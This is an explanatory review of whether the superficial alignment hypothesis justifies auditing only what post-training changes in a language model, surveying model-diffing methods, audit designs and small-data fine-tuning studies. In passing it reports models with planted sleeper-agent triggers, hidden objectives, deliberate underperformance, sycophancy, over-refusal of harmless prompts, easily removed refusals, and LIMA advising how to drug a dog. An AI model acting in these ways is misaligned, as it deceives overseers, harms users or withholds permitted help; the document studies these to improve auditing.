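# Does the superficial alignment hypothesis justify auditing only what post-training changed?

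## What post-training changes and what an audit of the change would examine

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn nearly all their knowledge and skills from ordinary text in the first and longest phase of training, and that later training mostly determines how they answer people. A group based largely at Meta AI proposed it in 2023. Judging whether a new model is safe to release takes a great deal of work. If later training changes little, an auditor could perhaps reduce that work by examining only what it changed.

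### From raw text to a released model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far (the prefix), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities through several dozen layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every position in the text, and the activations at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. These computations depend on the weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward.

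Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published the data and a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) for every stage. The smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called "midtraining", and on 50 billion more that included many long documents. The result is the base model. It continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

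Even this base model was trained on more than raw text. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked-out reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for later stages. During midtraining, which used under 2% of the tokens, the 7B model's average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Any comparison that starts from the base checkpoint omits that gain.

Everything after the base model is post-training. The version called Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three stages of it:

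- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. Olmo 3 7B Think had about 2.27 million examples, with reasoning that other language models had generated.
- **Preference training.** The model sees two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The method here was direct preference optimization (DPO), on 200,000 pairs. A strong model supplied the better answers and a much weaker one the worse.
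- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** The model writes several answers to each of about 105,000 prompts, and a program scores them, for instance by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Training then makes the above-average answers in each group more probable and the below-average ones less so. For the chat prompts another language model did the scoring, so "verifiable" is a slightly generous name for the mixture.

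Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training, which uses the contrast between better and worse answers, raised a development checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 72.9. Training the same checkpoint only to imitate the better answers lowered its average to 64.5.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe with eight stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes models that go through reinforcement learning, then DPO, and then a final stage that aligns them with a charter. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, reinforcement learning cut the average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. Someone who compared only the checkpoints before reinforcement learning and after DPO would see that answers got longer but miss the earlier drop.

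### What the hypothesis claims

The standard wording of the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples. *LIMA* proposed that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment then shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here meant the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In 2023 that was mostly imitation and learning from human preferences, before large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

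That sentence makes two claims. The first is that capabilities come from pretraining, and the second is that alignment teaches the model to choose among formats it could already produce. Suppose post-training adds no new skills but leaves the model inclined to flatter its users or to pursue a goal its developers never intended. The first claim would still be true, but the second would be false unless "format" were stretched to include flattery and hidden goals, which matter much more to an auditor than formatting such as bullet points.

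Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no precise definition, so supporters and critics can end up arguing about different claims. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the model's weights. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. In their experiments, however, getting the best performance out of a base model sometimes took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut the length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. So a capability can be present in a base model and still be hard to reach.

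### Three places to measure the change

The difference between two checkpoints, here called the delta, can mean three things. In what follows, θ is the old weights and θ′ is the new ones.

The weight delta, Δθ = θ′ − θ, is the new weights minus the old ones. Its usual summary is its norm divided by the norm of the old weights, ‖Δθ‖ / ‖θ‖.

The activation delta is the difference between the two models' activations on the same text, at the same layer and position: Δh = h′ − h. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this delta, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's.

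The output delta compares the next-token distributions p′ and p that the two models give after the same prefix. A single number for how far apart they are is a divergence. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. In plain words, draw tokens as the new model would and ask how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, the new model made them than the old one did; KL is the average. It is zero when the distributions match, it has no upper limit, and it changes if the two models swap places. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is tamer. It measures the KL divergence from each distribution to the midpoint between them and averages the two results, which makes it symmetric and keeps it below a fixed ceiling (log 2, about 0.69).

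These deltas need not agree in size. For example, suppose a toy model chooses between "yes" and "no" by multiplying each of 10,000 weights by an activation of 1 and adding the results. Half the weights are +1 and half are −1, so the sum is zero and "yes" gets 50%. Adding 0.0003 to every weight raises the sum to 3, and with the standard conversion from scores to probabilities "yes" now gets 95%. Yet the weight delta is only 0.03% as long as the original weight vector, and the activations have not changed. The KL divergence is 0.50 from the new model to the old and 0.86 from the old to the new, and the JS divergence is 0.14. If each weight had instead moved up or down by 0.0003 at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the probability of "yes" would typically have moved by less than one percentage point.

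Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found that SFT moved the weights of Olmo 3 7B Think by 15% of their length, DPO by 0.04% and RLVR by 0.08%. Shiromani also measured each change's leverage, which is its effect on next-token predictions divided by the effect of a random change of equal size. Leverage was about 5 for SFT, 3,300 for DPO and 410 for RLVR. A late stretch of base-model training moved the weights by more than a third, but its leverage was about 1, the same as a random change. Because leverage measures effect per unit of movement, DPO's higher figure does not mean that it changed the model more than SFT did in total. Still, these results show that the length of a weight delta is close to useless as a measure of how much there is to audit.

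Such a small step can still change behaviour substantially. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with its user. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and RLVR did not undo the rise. The preference data described in the paper match the Instruct branch of Olmo 3, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. Shiromani puts the weight change from DPO in that branch at 0.09%.

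The location of a change matters as well. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports on two 120-billion-weight models whose weights changed by about the same tiny proportion but whose benchmark gains differed. In one model, 43% of the change (by squared length) was in a component that the other model stored at too low a precision for the update to register.

Activation changes of equal length can also have very different effects on a model's output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) approximates the KL divergence caused by a small activation change δh as ½ δhᵀGδh, where G is a matrix describing how sensitive the output is in each direction. The formula closely matched the measured divergence in eleven models, though the largest had only 1.5 billion weights.

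An auditor can also miss a change by comparing activations at the wrong token positions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers could predict the right answer from the activations quite well, but the models used this information poorly when answering, and on average post-training made their answers worse. On a different task, though, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training repaired the answers of several base models. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, Laubrock traced the damage to SFT. From the middle layers onward, the damage was in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question, so an auditor who compared activations only over the text would have missed most of it.

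### What an auditor has to vouch for

Vouching for a released model means making a claim about how it will behave in use, including in situations nobody tested. Some worries are about what the model tends to do. It might have a hidden objective, a goal that shapes its actions without showing in ordinary answers. It might also do something harmful only rarely. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, yet at a million answers a day that behaviour would occur about 100 times daily. Or the model might behave well on normal inputs and badly on strange ones. To study this last problem, researchers build "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Work published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, has used them to test a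 method for comparing checkpoints.

Dangerous capabilities are a different worry. They include any harmful help that someone could get from the model by trying hard, such as real help with a weapon, whether or not the model ever produces it unprompted.

Developers mostly look for such problems with fixed sets of tests. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that a test finds only what its designers thought to measure. This limitation is a large part of the appeal of model diffing, a family of methods for finding and interpreting differences between two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues popularised the term in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It draws on an analogy with software, where a programmer reviewing an update reads the changed lines, not the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) draws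 the same comparison. Some of the methods are very simple. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire exaggerates the output delta and samples text from the result, so that rare new behaviours come up more often.

An audit can use this idea in two ways. In a *delta-only audit*, the auditor examines the delta from an earlier checkpoint and vouches for the released model on that basis alone. In a *delta-first audit*, the auditor uses the delta to decide where to look but also tests the whole model, so if the delta is misleading, the other tests may still catch the problem. A delta-only audit lacks that protection, and it also has to assume that a change makes sense by itself. That assumption failed in the toy model, where an auditor could not interpret the addition of 0.0003 to each weight without knowing which activations those weights multiply.

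The choice of earlier checkpoint matters just as much. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page quotes a passage from Anthropic's researchers in which the comparison is with a "previously deployed model". The page also gives a narrower sense of model diffing, which is comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base.

The superficial alignment hypothesis bears only on the comparison with the base model. If a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, its difference from the base should be simple to describe, but the comparison won't reveal a dangerous capability acquired in pretraining, because both models have it.

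A previous release used as the reference has test results and a record of public use, so finding that nothing important has changed since then is useful evidence about the new release. The comparison still won't reveal any flaw the two releases share. The new release may be built on a newly pretrained base, in which case the difference includes a whole pretraining run, which the hypothesis doesn't cover, and it may not be possible to subtract one set of weights from the other. Small changes can also add up. An auditor who approves ten releases because each differs only slightly from the last has never compared the tenth with the first.

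## Three views on whether examining the change is enough

Researchers who compare checkpoints broadly agree that the comparison helps an auditor, but whether it can replace an audit of the finished model remains open. One possible view is that examining the change is enough. A second is that an auditor should start with the change and then test the whole model. A third is that the audit should cover the whole model from the start.

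### The change is enough

Model diffing is older than the analogy to software review that usually opens the case for this view. Lindsey and colleagues credit the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, with first stating the problem in 2018. Olah pitched model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. According to LessWrong, the phrase "model diffing" comes from Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Olah called a "pretty accurate description" in the comments.

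Hubinger's post on how interpretability could make AI safer treats auditing and model diffing separately. Auditing means using every available tool to find out what a model has learned before it is deployed. The Clarity team measured its progress with a game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher received only the altered network and had to work out what had been changed without looking at its errors. The post discusses model diffing in a passage on giving a model feedback during training, where it would let an overseer follow how the model was changing. So in the source of the phrase, the auditor examines the finished network without access to the earlier copy.

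The post compares interpretability to reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can read, perhaps as much code as the Linux kernel. This comparison matters for the later analogy to reviewing software updates, which the post doesn't mention. A programmer can make sense of 50 changed lines because they could read the other million if they had to.

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues added the comparison with software review, writing that one "might hope" to review a model's safety by looking at how it differs from one already deployed. They treat comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base as a further application, and a pressing one, because many theoretical arguments suggest that fine-tuned models are more likely to be dangerous, especially after reinforcement learning. They also cite studies in which fine-tuned models reused the base model's mechanisms or masked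 its capabilities in a way that was easy to reverse. Based on these studies, they hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was.

Anthropic's 2026 article on its "diff" tool puts the analogy most boldly. It says that no programmer would audit a million lines from scratch to approve an update, and that an encyclopedia editor would check only the new entries, since these are "the only place new errors could have been introduced". Both comparisons assume that somebody has already checked the old text, and the article recommends base-to-fine-tune comparison for modified versions of a *trusted* earlier model. As a practical example, it cites the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, which a comparison with the previous version might have caught. But the article also says that the method is no silver bullet and calls it a screening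 tool. The underlying paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), claims only that the method is a viable way to identify meaningful differences in behaviour.

The other support for this view is that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pretraining. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues reason from this, and from pretraining's role in establishing a model's general knowledge and most of its internal mechanisms, that the changes from fine-tuning should be limited in scope. That would make them easier to understand than the whole model. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues start from the same fact and hypothesise that fine-tuning mostly reweights or refocuses existing behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites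 earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay "remarkably close" to their pretrained versions in weight space.

The change is a reasonable guess about where to look, but post-training that takes little effort can still have a large effect, as proponents of this view know. Minder and colleagues note that several studies have proposed that fine-tuning repurposes existing capabilities rather than creating new ones, but say that conclusive evidence "remains elusive".

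A few sources go further than saying the change is easier to understand. Kissane and colleagues (2024) write in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that what changed during fine-tuning "seems likely to capture most safety-relevant circuitry" while leaving out many less relevant capabilities. The reasoning is that developers worry about flattery, deception and gaming of rewards, and that these emerge when a model learns to please a grader. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* makes the same argument, but concedes in a footnote that base models can probably show these behaviours too, though fine-tuning likely changes how often they appear and what triggers them.

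The closest thing to a strict claim comes from a survey of safety research associated with LessWrong. Its entry on model diffing says that "maybe" researchers could detect whether fine-tuning had introduced dangerous capabilities or deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) "without needing to re-analyze the entire model". The claim is tentative, and the word "introduced" limits it to dangers that came from fine-tuning, which excludes any already in the base model.

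#### A certificate for the change

The most exact version of the view comes from Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer commits to a region *E* of inputs where the update is supposed to change the model's decisions, and publishes a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that would expose any later edit. After training, an auditor runs the old and new models on the same traffic and counts the decisions that differ outside *E*. Usama and Qadir call that rate the leakage, λ. If *m* is the share of traffic inside *E* and λᵢₙ is the rate of changed decisions there, then the overall rate of changed decisions is

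φ = *m* λᵢₙ + (1 − *m*) λ.

The formula shows why an auditor can't just cap the total amount of change. One policy update to a Qwen model had *m* = 8.9% and λᵢₙ = 23.7%, so it would have changed 2.1% of all decisions even with no leakage. A 1% cap on φ would reject that update even if it changed only the decisions it was meant to change. A cap on λ would avoid this problem, and an auditor can check it without labelled answers by testing whether the two models agree.

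Certifying a well-contained update takes few inputs. By Usama and Qadir's formula, an auditor who sees no changed decisions outside *E* can certify leakage below 5%, with a 5% risk of error, after 158 inputs. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 59, but the additional inputs let the auditor check the results continuously and stop at any time.

Updates trained in the usual way did much worse. Usama and Qadir trained models on single domains and policies with LoRA, which learns a small add-on to the weights. Only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. One medical update raised accuracy outside its region by 1.1 points, which looks harmless, but it also changed 9.9% of the decisions there. Training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts brought several kinds of update within the 5% limit. This worked on multiple-choice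 questions but not on open-ended chat, where batching the inputs differently changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even from the unchanged model.

Usama and Qadir point out that even a perfect certificate shows where an update acted, not whether the changes are good. It also uses the old model as the standard, so a harmful answer that both models give counts as no change. The 5% limit is also loose for safety work, since it is 500 times the rate of a new behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers.

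#### The argument in five premises

None of these authors argues for auditing only what post-training changed. They call diffing tractable, promising or useful, which is compatible with wanting other tests too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tried two methods on 56 models with planted behaviours and concluded that diffing is "an effective technique" for auditing, though it may still miss things.

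The strict version is best understood as the limiting form of their argument, the point it reaches if every hopeful assumption holds. It is worth writing out because the largest saving, skipping the audit of the whole model, depends on it. It needs five premises:

1. The change is small. Post-training leaves nearly all of the base model's knowledge, skills and internal mechanisms as they were.
2. It stays small under reasoning training, where developers may use reinforcement learning on a large scale.
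3. A small change has small consequences, so a short list of differences cannot conceal a large shift in behaviour.
4. The base is already vetted, and whatever the two models share is therefore acceptable.
5. The tools read the change fully. Any difference that matters for safety shows up in the auditor's results.

The superficial alignment hypothesis supports premise 1 only for capabilities. It supports premise 2 if it also holds for a kind of training that was not yet common when Zhou and colleagues proposed it. It offers little support for premise 3, because a change that is simple to describe, such as "agree with the user", can affect every conversation. It doesn't address whether anyone has vetted the base model or how good the tools are.

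The premise that the base model was vetted matters more than the premise that the change is small. If the change were large, the auditor would have more to read but could still, in principle, read it all. But if nobody had vetted the base, the auditor could interpret every difference correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah said that agents trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained in other ways. Minder and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for exploiting its reward signal and acting deceptively. They offer this as a reason to use model diffing, but it is also a reason to doubt that premise 2, "little computation, limited change", will hold for the training that worries people most.

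Premise 5 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an auditor has to find a difference and also show that it came from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists attributing a fine-tuned model's features to the fine-tuning as a challenge. (A feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally corresponds to one concept.) If an auditor builds one dictionary of features from the base model reading web text and another from the chat model reading conversations, some of the differences will come from the text rather than the model. The survey describes a remedy that adjusts a single dictionary in stages, first to the base model reading the fine-tuning data, then to the fine-tuned model reading the original data, and finally to the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. The auditor can then distinguish features that change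 with the text alone from those that change with the model.

### Start with the change, then test the whole model

Programmers do not normally approve an important update just by reading the diff. They also run the program's tests, including old ones, because a changed line can break code that nobody touched. The software analogy therefore supports starting an audit with what post-training changed more than it supports auditing only that.

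Diffing researchers also tend to recommend this in their practical advice. Kocher and colleagues want auditors to use their method as "one of the first steps in any auditing effort", to find leads for further investigation. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) also draws the software comparison, but presents diffing as a complement to standard evaluations.

Its strongest argument is that some changes are nearly impossible to notice without a reference model. The Google DeepMind team altered models in subtle ways, for example by switching the indentation of Python code from four spaces to two or the reverse. Both styles are normal, so an auditor who sees only the altered model has no reason to remark on it, whereas one who can send the same prompt to both models sees the switch at once. The team had an AI agent write its own prompts and compare the two models'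 answers, and it almost always did better than a similar agent with access to only one model. But when the team tried it on a model trained to assume that its user was female, the agent found several real differences and missed that one. The team attributes the miss to other, more noticeable changes that the test model had picked up during training. Ordinary post-training also changes many things at once, so an auditor could easily face the same problem.

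A good lead can make a rare behaviour much easier to catch. The harmful behaviour in the earlier example occurs once in 10,000 answers, so a test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Suppose it occurs only on one topic, which makes up 1 in 200 requests, so that the rate on that topic is 1 in 50. If the delta points to that topic and the auditor uses 100 of the 1,000 prompts on it, those 100 have an 87% chance of catching the behaviour. If the delta points somewhere else, the auditor has to rely on the other 900 random prompts, which have about a 9% chance.

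The last figure is the main weakness of the delta-first approach. Testing the whole model is supposed to catch what the delta misses, but light general testing catches little. Kocher and colleagues give two examples of how hard auditing is. In one exercise, teams had to uncover the hidden objective of a model that its makers had trained on 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and some teams failed after tens of hours. In another, auditors had to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on what, and they classified only one correctly. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs in a replication of the first model. Those words would give auditors an excellent start, but they would be a very poor basis for certifying the model.

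Comparison can also help before post-training is finished. Goodfire proposes running a few steps of post-training, exaggerating the difference they make, and looking for side effects that would otherwise appear only late in the run.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, describes a routine version of the delta-first approach for systems that change often. It recommends testing each update on two sets of requests, a permanent one that makes versions comparable and a fresh one that reflects new conditions. For each request it records the kind of outcome: whether the system answered, abstained, passed the request to a human or authorised an action. The drift between versions *t* and *t* + 1 is the probability that this outcome changes,

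*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is version *t*'s outcome on request *x*. A nonzero *D* doesn't count as a failure, since the update may have improved matters. It gives the operator a list of requests to inspect. If both versions answer a medical question and only the new one gets the dose wrong, *D* stays at zero, so *RADE* pairs the measure with separate scoring of whether answers are correct.

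The auditor has to test the whole model anyway, so the approach mostly redirects effort rather than saving it. An auditor with a fixed budget can spend more of it on what changed and still keep a reserve for everything else. How large the reserve should be depends largely on premises 4 and 5. It can be small if the auditor has good reason to trust the base model and the tools.

### Audit the whole model

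The strongest argument for auditing the whole model is that the superficial alignment hypothesis supports doing so. If a model's capabilities come from pretraining, an audit of only what post-training changed will miss them. Suppose a base model has learned from its training text how to make a nerve agent, and post-training teaches it to refuse requests for instructions. The change contains the refusal but not the chemistry, which both models have. An auditor who examines only the change would see that the model had become safer and approve it without checking its dangerous knowledge.

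If the hypothesis is false and post-training adds substantial capabilities, some of the dangerous ones will be in the delta, where the auditor might find them. But the auditor can no longer use the hypothesis as a reason to expect the delta to be small. So for dangerous capabilities, the hypothesis doesn't justify a delta-only audit whether it is true or false.

The argument is weaker against audits of what a model tends to do. If post-training makes a model sycophantic, auditors are right to look for the sycophancy in what post-training changed. But tendencies can also start before post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding suitable synthetic text to the pretraining data improves a model's later alignment, and that this complements post-training.

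Skipping what the model learned in pretraining matters less if its refusals are hard to remove. If they were impossible to remove, its knowledge of chemistry would be harmless in practice. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gathers evidence that they are easy to remove. Fine-tuning on as few as 10 adversarial examples made aligned models comply with harmful requests, and safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. One work it cites argues that further fine-tuning pulls aligned models back toward their pretraining distribution. The studies of reversible masking that gave Lindsey and colleagues hope that the change might be small also suggest that refusals can be removed, because a small change can mask capabilities while leaving them in the model.

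*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, accepts that some post-training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning, but denies that this shows post-training affects only style or always leaves reasoning circuits unchanged. An advocate of whole-model audits can accept both points, because the case for examining the base model does not require everything important to be there.

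The closest published argument to this one is in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges. It holds that the hypothesis, and the later finding that aligned models differ from their base models mostly in stylistic tokens, "should have prompted critical reflection" on whether current safety measures work. The paper questions the measures themselves and doesn't discuss audits of what post-training changed, but it draws the same inference, that if alignment is superficial, people should be more suspicious of the underlying model.

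#### The reply: audit the base once

The best reply is that an auditor can examine the base model thoroughly once and reuse the result for every model built on it. Suppose a full audit takes 100 units of effort and an audit of what post-training changed takes 20. Auditing the base once and then the changes in ten releases would take 300 units, compared with 1,000 for ten full audits. The audit of the base would supply premise 4, which otherwise assumes that this work has been done.

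Safety engineers already use safety cases for such reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for systems that keep changing, in which developers make "marginal" claims that compare the new configuration with the previous one. The evidence includes regression tests, incident trends and records that trace each result to a particular version. A marginal claim can establish that the new version is about as safe as the old one, but developers still need the earlier safety case to establish how safe the old one was.

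*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts part of the reply and limits the rest. It says that evaluators don't have to repeat everything when releases are frequent, because they can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. But claims about a model's *outputs* need new evidence once the model has changed materially, and the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad the claim is. All three factors call for more retesting when the claim is that a widely used model is safe in general after post-training, which changes the outputs in ways that are hard to interpret.

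Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certification has to go beyond checking a model's outputs on given inputs, and must also consider the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. If they are right, a base model's clean record on ordinary tests in the first audit is weak evidence about the models later trained from it.

Auditing the base model and the change separately can also miss a danger. Asked for dangerous instructions, a base model may respond with more questions, and an auditor could conclude that it lacks the knowledge. Post-training then makes the knowledge easy to reach. A second auditor, comparing the two models, finds that the new one follows instructions better and that its training data contained no dangerous chemistry, and so doesn't object either. Both reports could be accurate, and the released model would still give the instructions.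 This worry is more than theoretical, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training greatly shortened the program needed to get good performance out of a model.

An auditor can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the base model to bring out the worst it can do, then vetting the result. This is itself a demanding audit of a post-trained model. Its findings about capabilities can carry over to later releases as long as the developer keeps the same base model and doesn't become better than the auditor was at drawing out those capabilities.

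## What LIMA and other small-data experiments show

Premise 1 is that post-training leaves the base model nearly unchanged. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers turned a base model into a good assistant with very little training data. The best known is LIMA, which introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. Researchers still disagree about what its results mean.

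### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, to imitate the answers to 1,000 prompts, without any preference training or reinforcement learning. They collected 750 of the prompts and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 more themselves and adapted 50 from a set of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The dataset contained about 750,000 tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining text is about eight million times as long.

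They then gave the resulting model, also named LIMA, 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared each of its answers with one from another model and either picked the better answer or reported that neither was significantly better. LIMA won or tied 43% of its comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. It also tended to beat a copy of the same base model that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

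Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand. Half were excellent, another 38% met the prompt's requirements, and 12% failed. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data, so they added some that did not. Of the 20 answers without a related training example, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. The model was evidently doing more than filling in familiar templates, though 20 answers is a small sample.

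A test of conversation is better evidence for the hypothesis than any of these scores. The 1,000 training examples were all single questions with single answers, and in live conversations the model failed at 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues and trained it again, and it failed at 1 of 46 turns. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model how to converse, so it had presumably learned that in pretraining, and the dialogues taught it when to use the skill.

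### Thirteen examples of refusing

Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts contained toxic or malicious requests. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that refused at least part of each request and explained why. To test the effect, they examined LIMA's responses to 30 sensitive prompts in the test set. LIMA answered 80% of them safely, but only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address, but did worse when the bad intent was only implied. One prompt came from someone who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog that would "look natural", because the dog kept waking the baby. LIMA recommended Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, and gave guidelines for administering it. The answer is good in style, since it is friendly, well organised and even mentions side effects, but it helps someone drug another person's pet.

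So the same small dataset taught style quite well but safety rather badly. This doesn't prove that safety is harder to teach, since only 13 examples were about it. The test was also very small. Six safe responses to ten malicious prompts are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues reported no results for GPT-4, Claude or the other models on these prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether 80% was good for 2023.

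Safety also needs a higher standard than style. A model that organises one answer in ten badly is still useful, but if one attempt in ten at a malicious request succeeds, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting what they want. Zhou and colleagues said that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

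Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried larger numbers of safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions, and 44 of the first 50 answers it gave to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its answers much less harmful without lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. This favours the hypothesis, because a modest amount of data greatly changed the model's behaviour but not its abilities.

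But the model had learned something rather crude. With 2,000 safety examples, it was overcautious on more than half of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to "shoot a photo". Bianchi and colleagues also made two training sets from the same requests, one phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and the other as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the questions were more likely to comply with unsafe instructions than models trained on the instructions. If the models had learned not to help with burglary, the phrasing should not have mattered so much.

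An auditor could read all 2,000 of those examples, find nothing wrong and still not know which requests the model would refuse. Bianchi and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks on the refusals, so their results apply only to ordinary malicious requests, which are easier for a model to refuse.

### What the preference scores missed

LIMA's evaluation was limited for such a broad claim. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the test prompts themselves. They tried to separate the writers of test prompts from the writers of training prompts, but admit that the two groups had significant contact beforehand. Their headline figures count ties as successes for LIMA. Crowd workers found GPT-4's answer significantly better than LIMA's 57% of the time, and Claude's 54% of the time. Most importantly, Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge.

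People's preferences between chat answers can't establish where a model's capabilities in general come from. Human judgement does avoid some problems with benchmarks, whose questions leak into training data and, in many cases, are poorly designed. LIMA's result was also impressive, because it was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and still won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time.

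Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* how misleading such preferences can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the same judging instructions that Zhou and colleagues had used, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time. It favoured the LIMA-trained copy's chatty style even though that copy usually got the answer wrong. On questions that require combining several facts, the judge did prefer the more accurate copy, so preferences aren't always wrong.

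Their main experiment measured how performance grows with the number of examples. They fine-tuned base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step question answering, and found that performance *P* roughly followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*),

where *b* depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%, but the models kept improving well beyond the point at which they had picked up the format.

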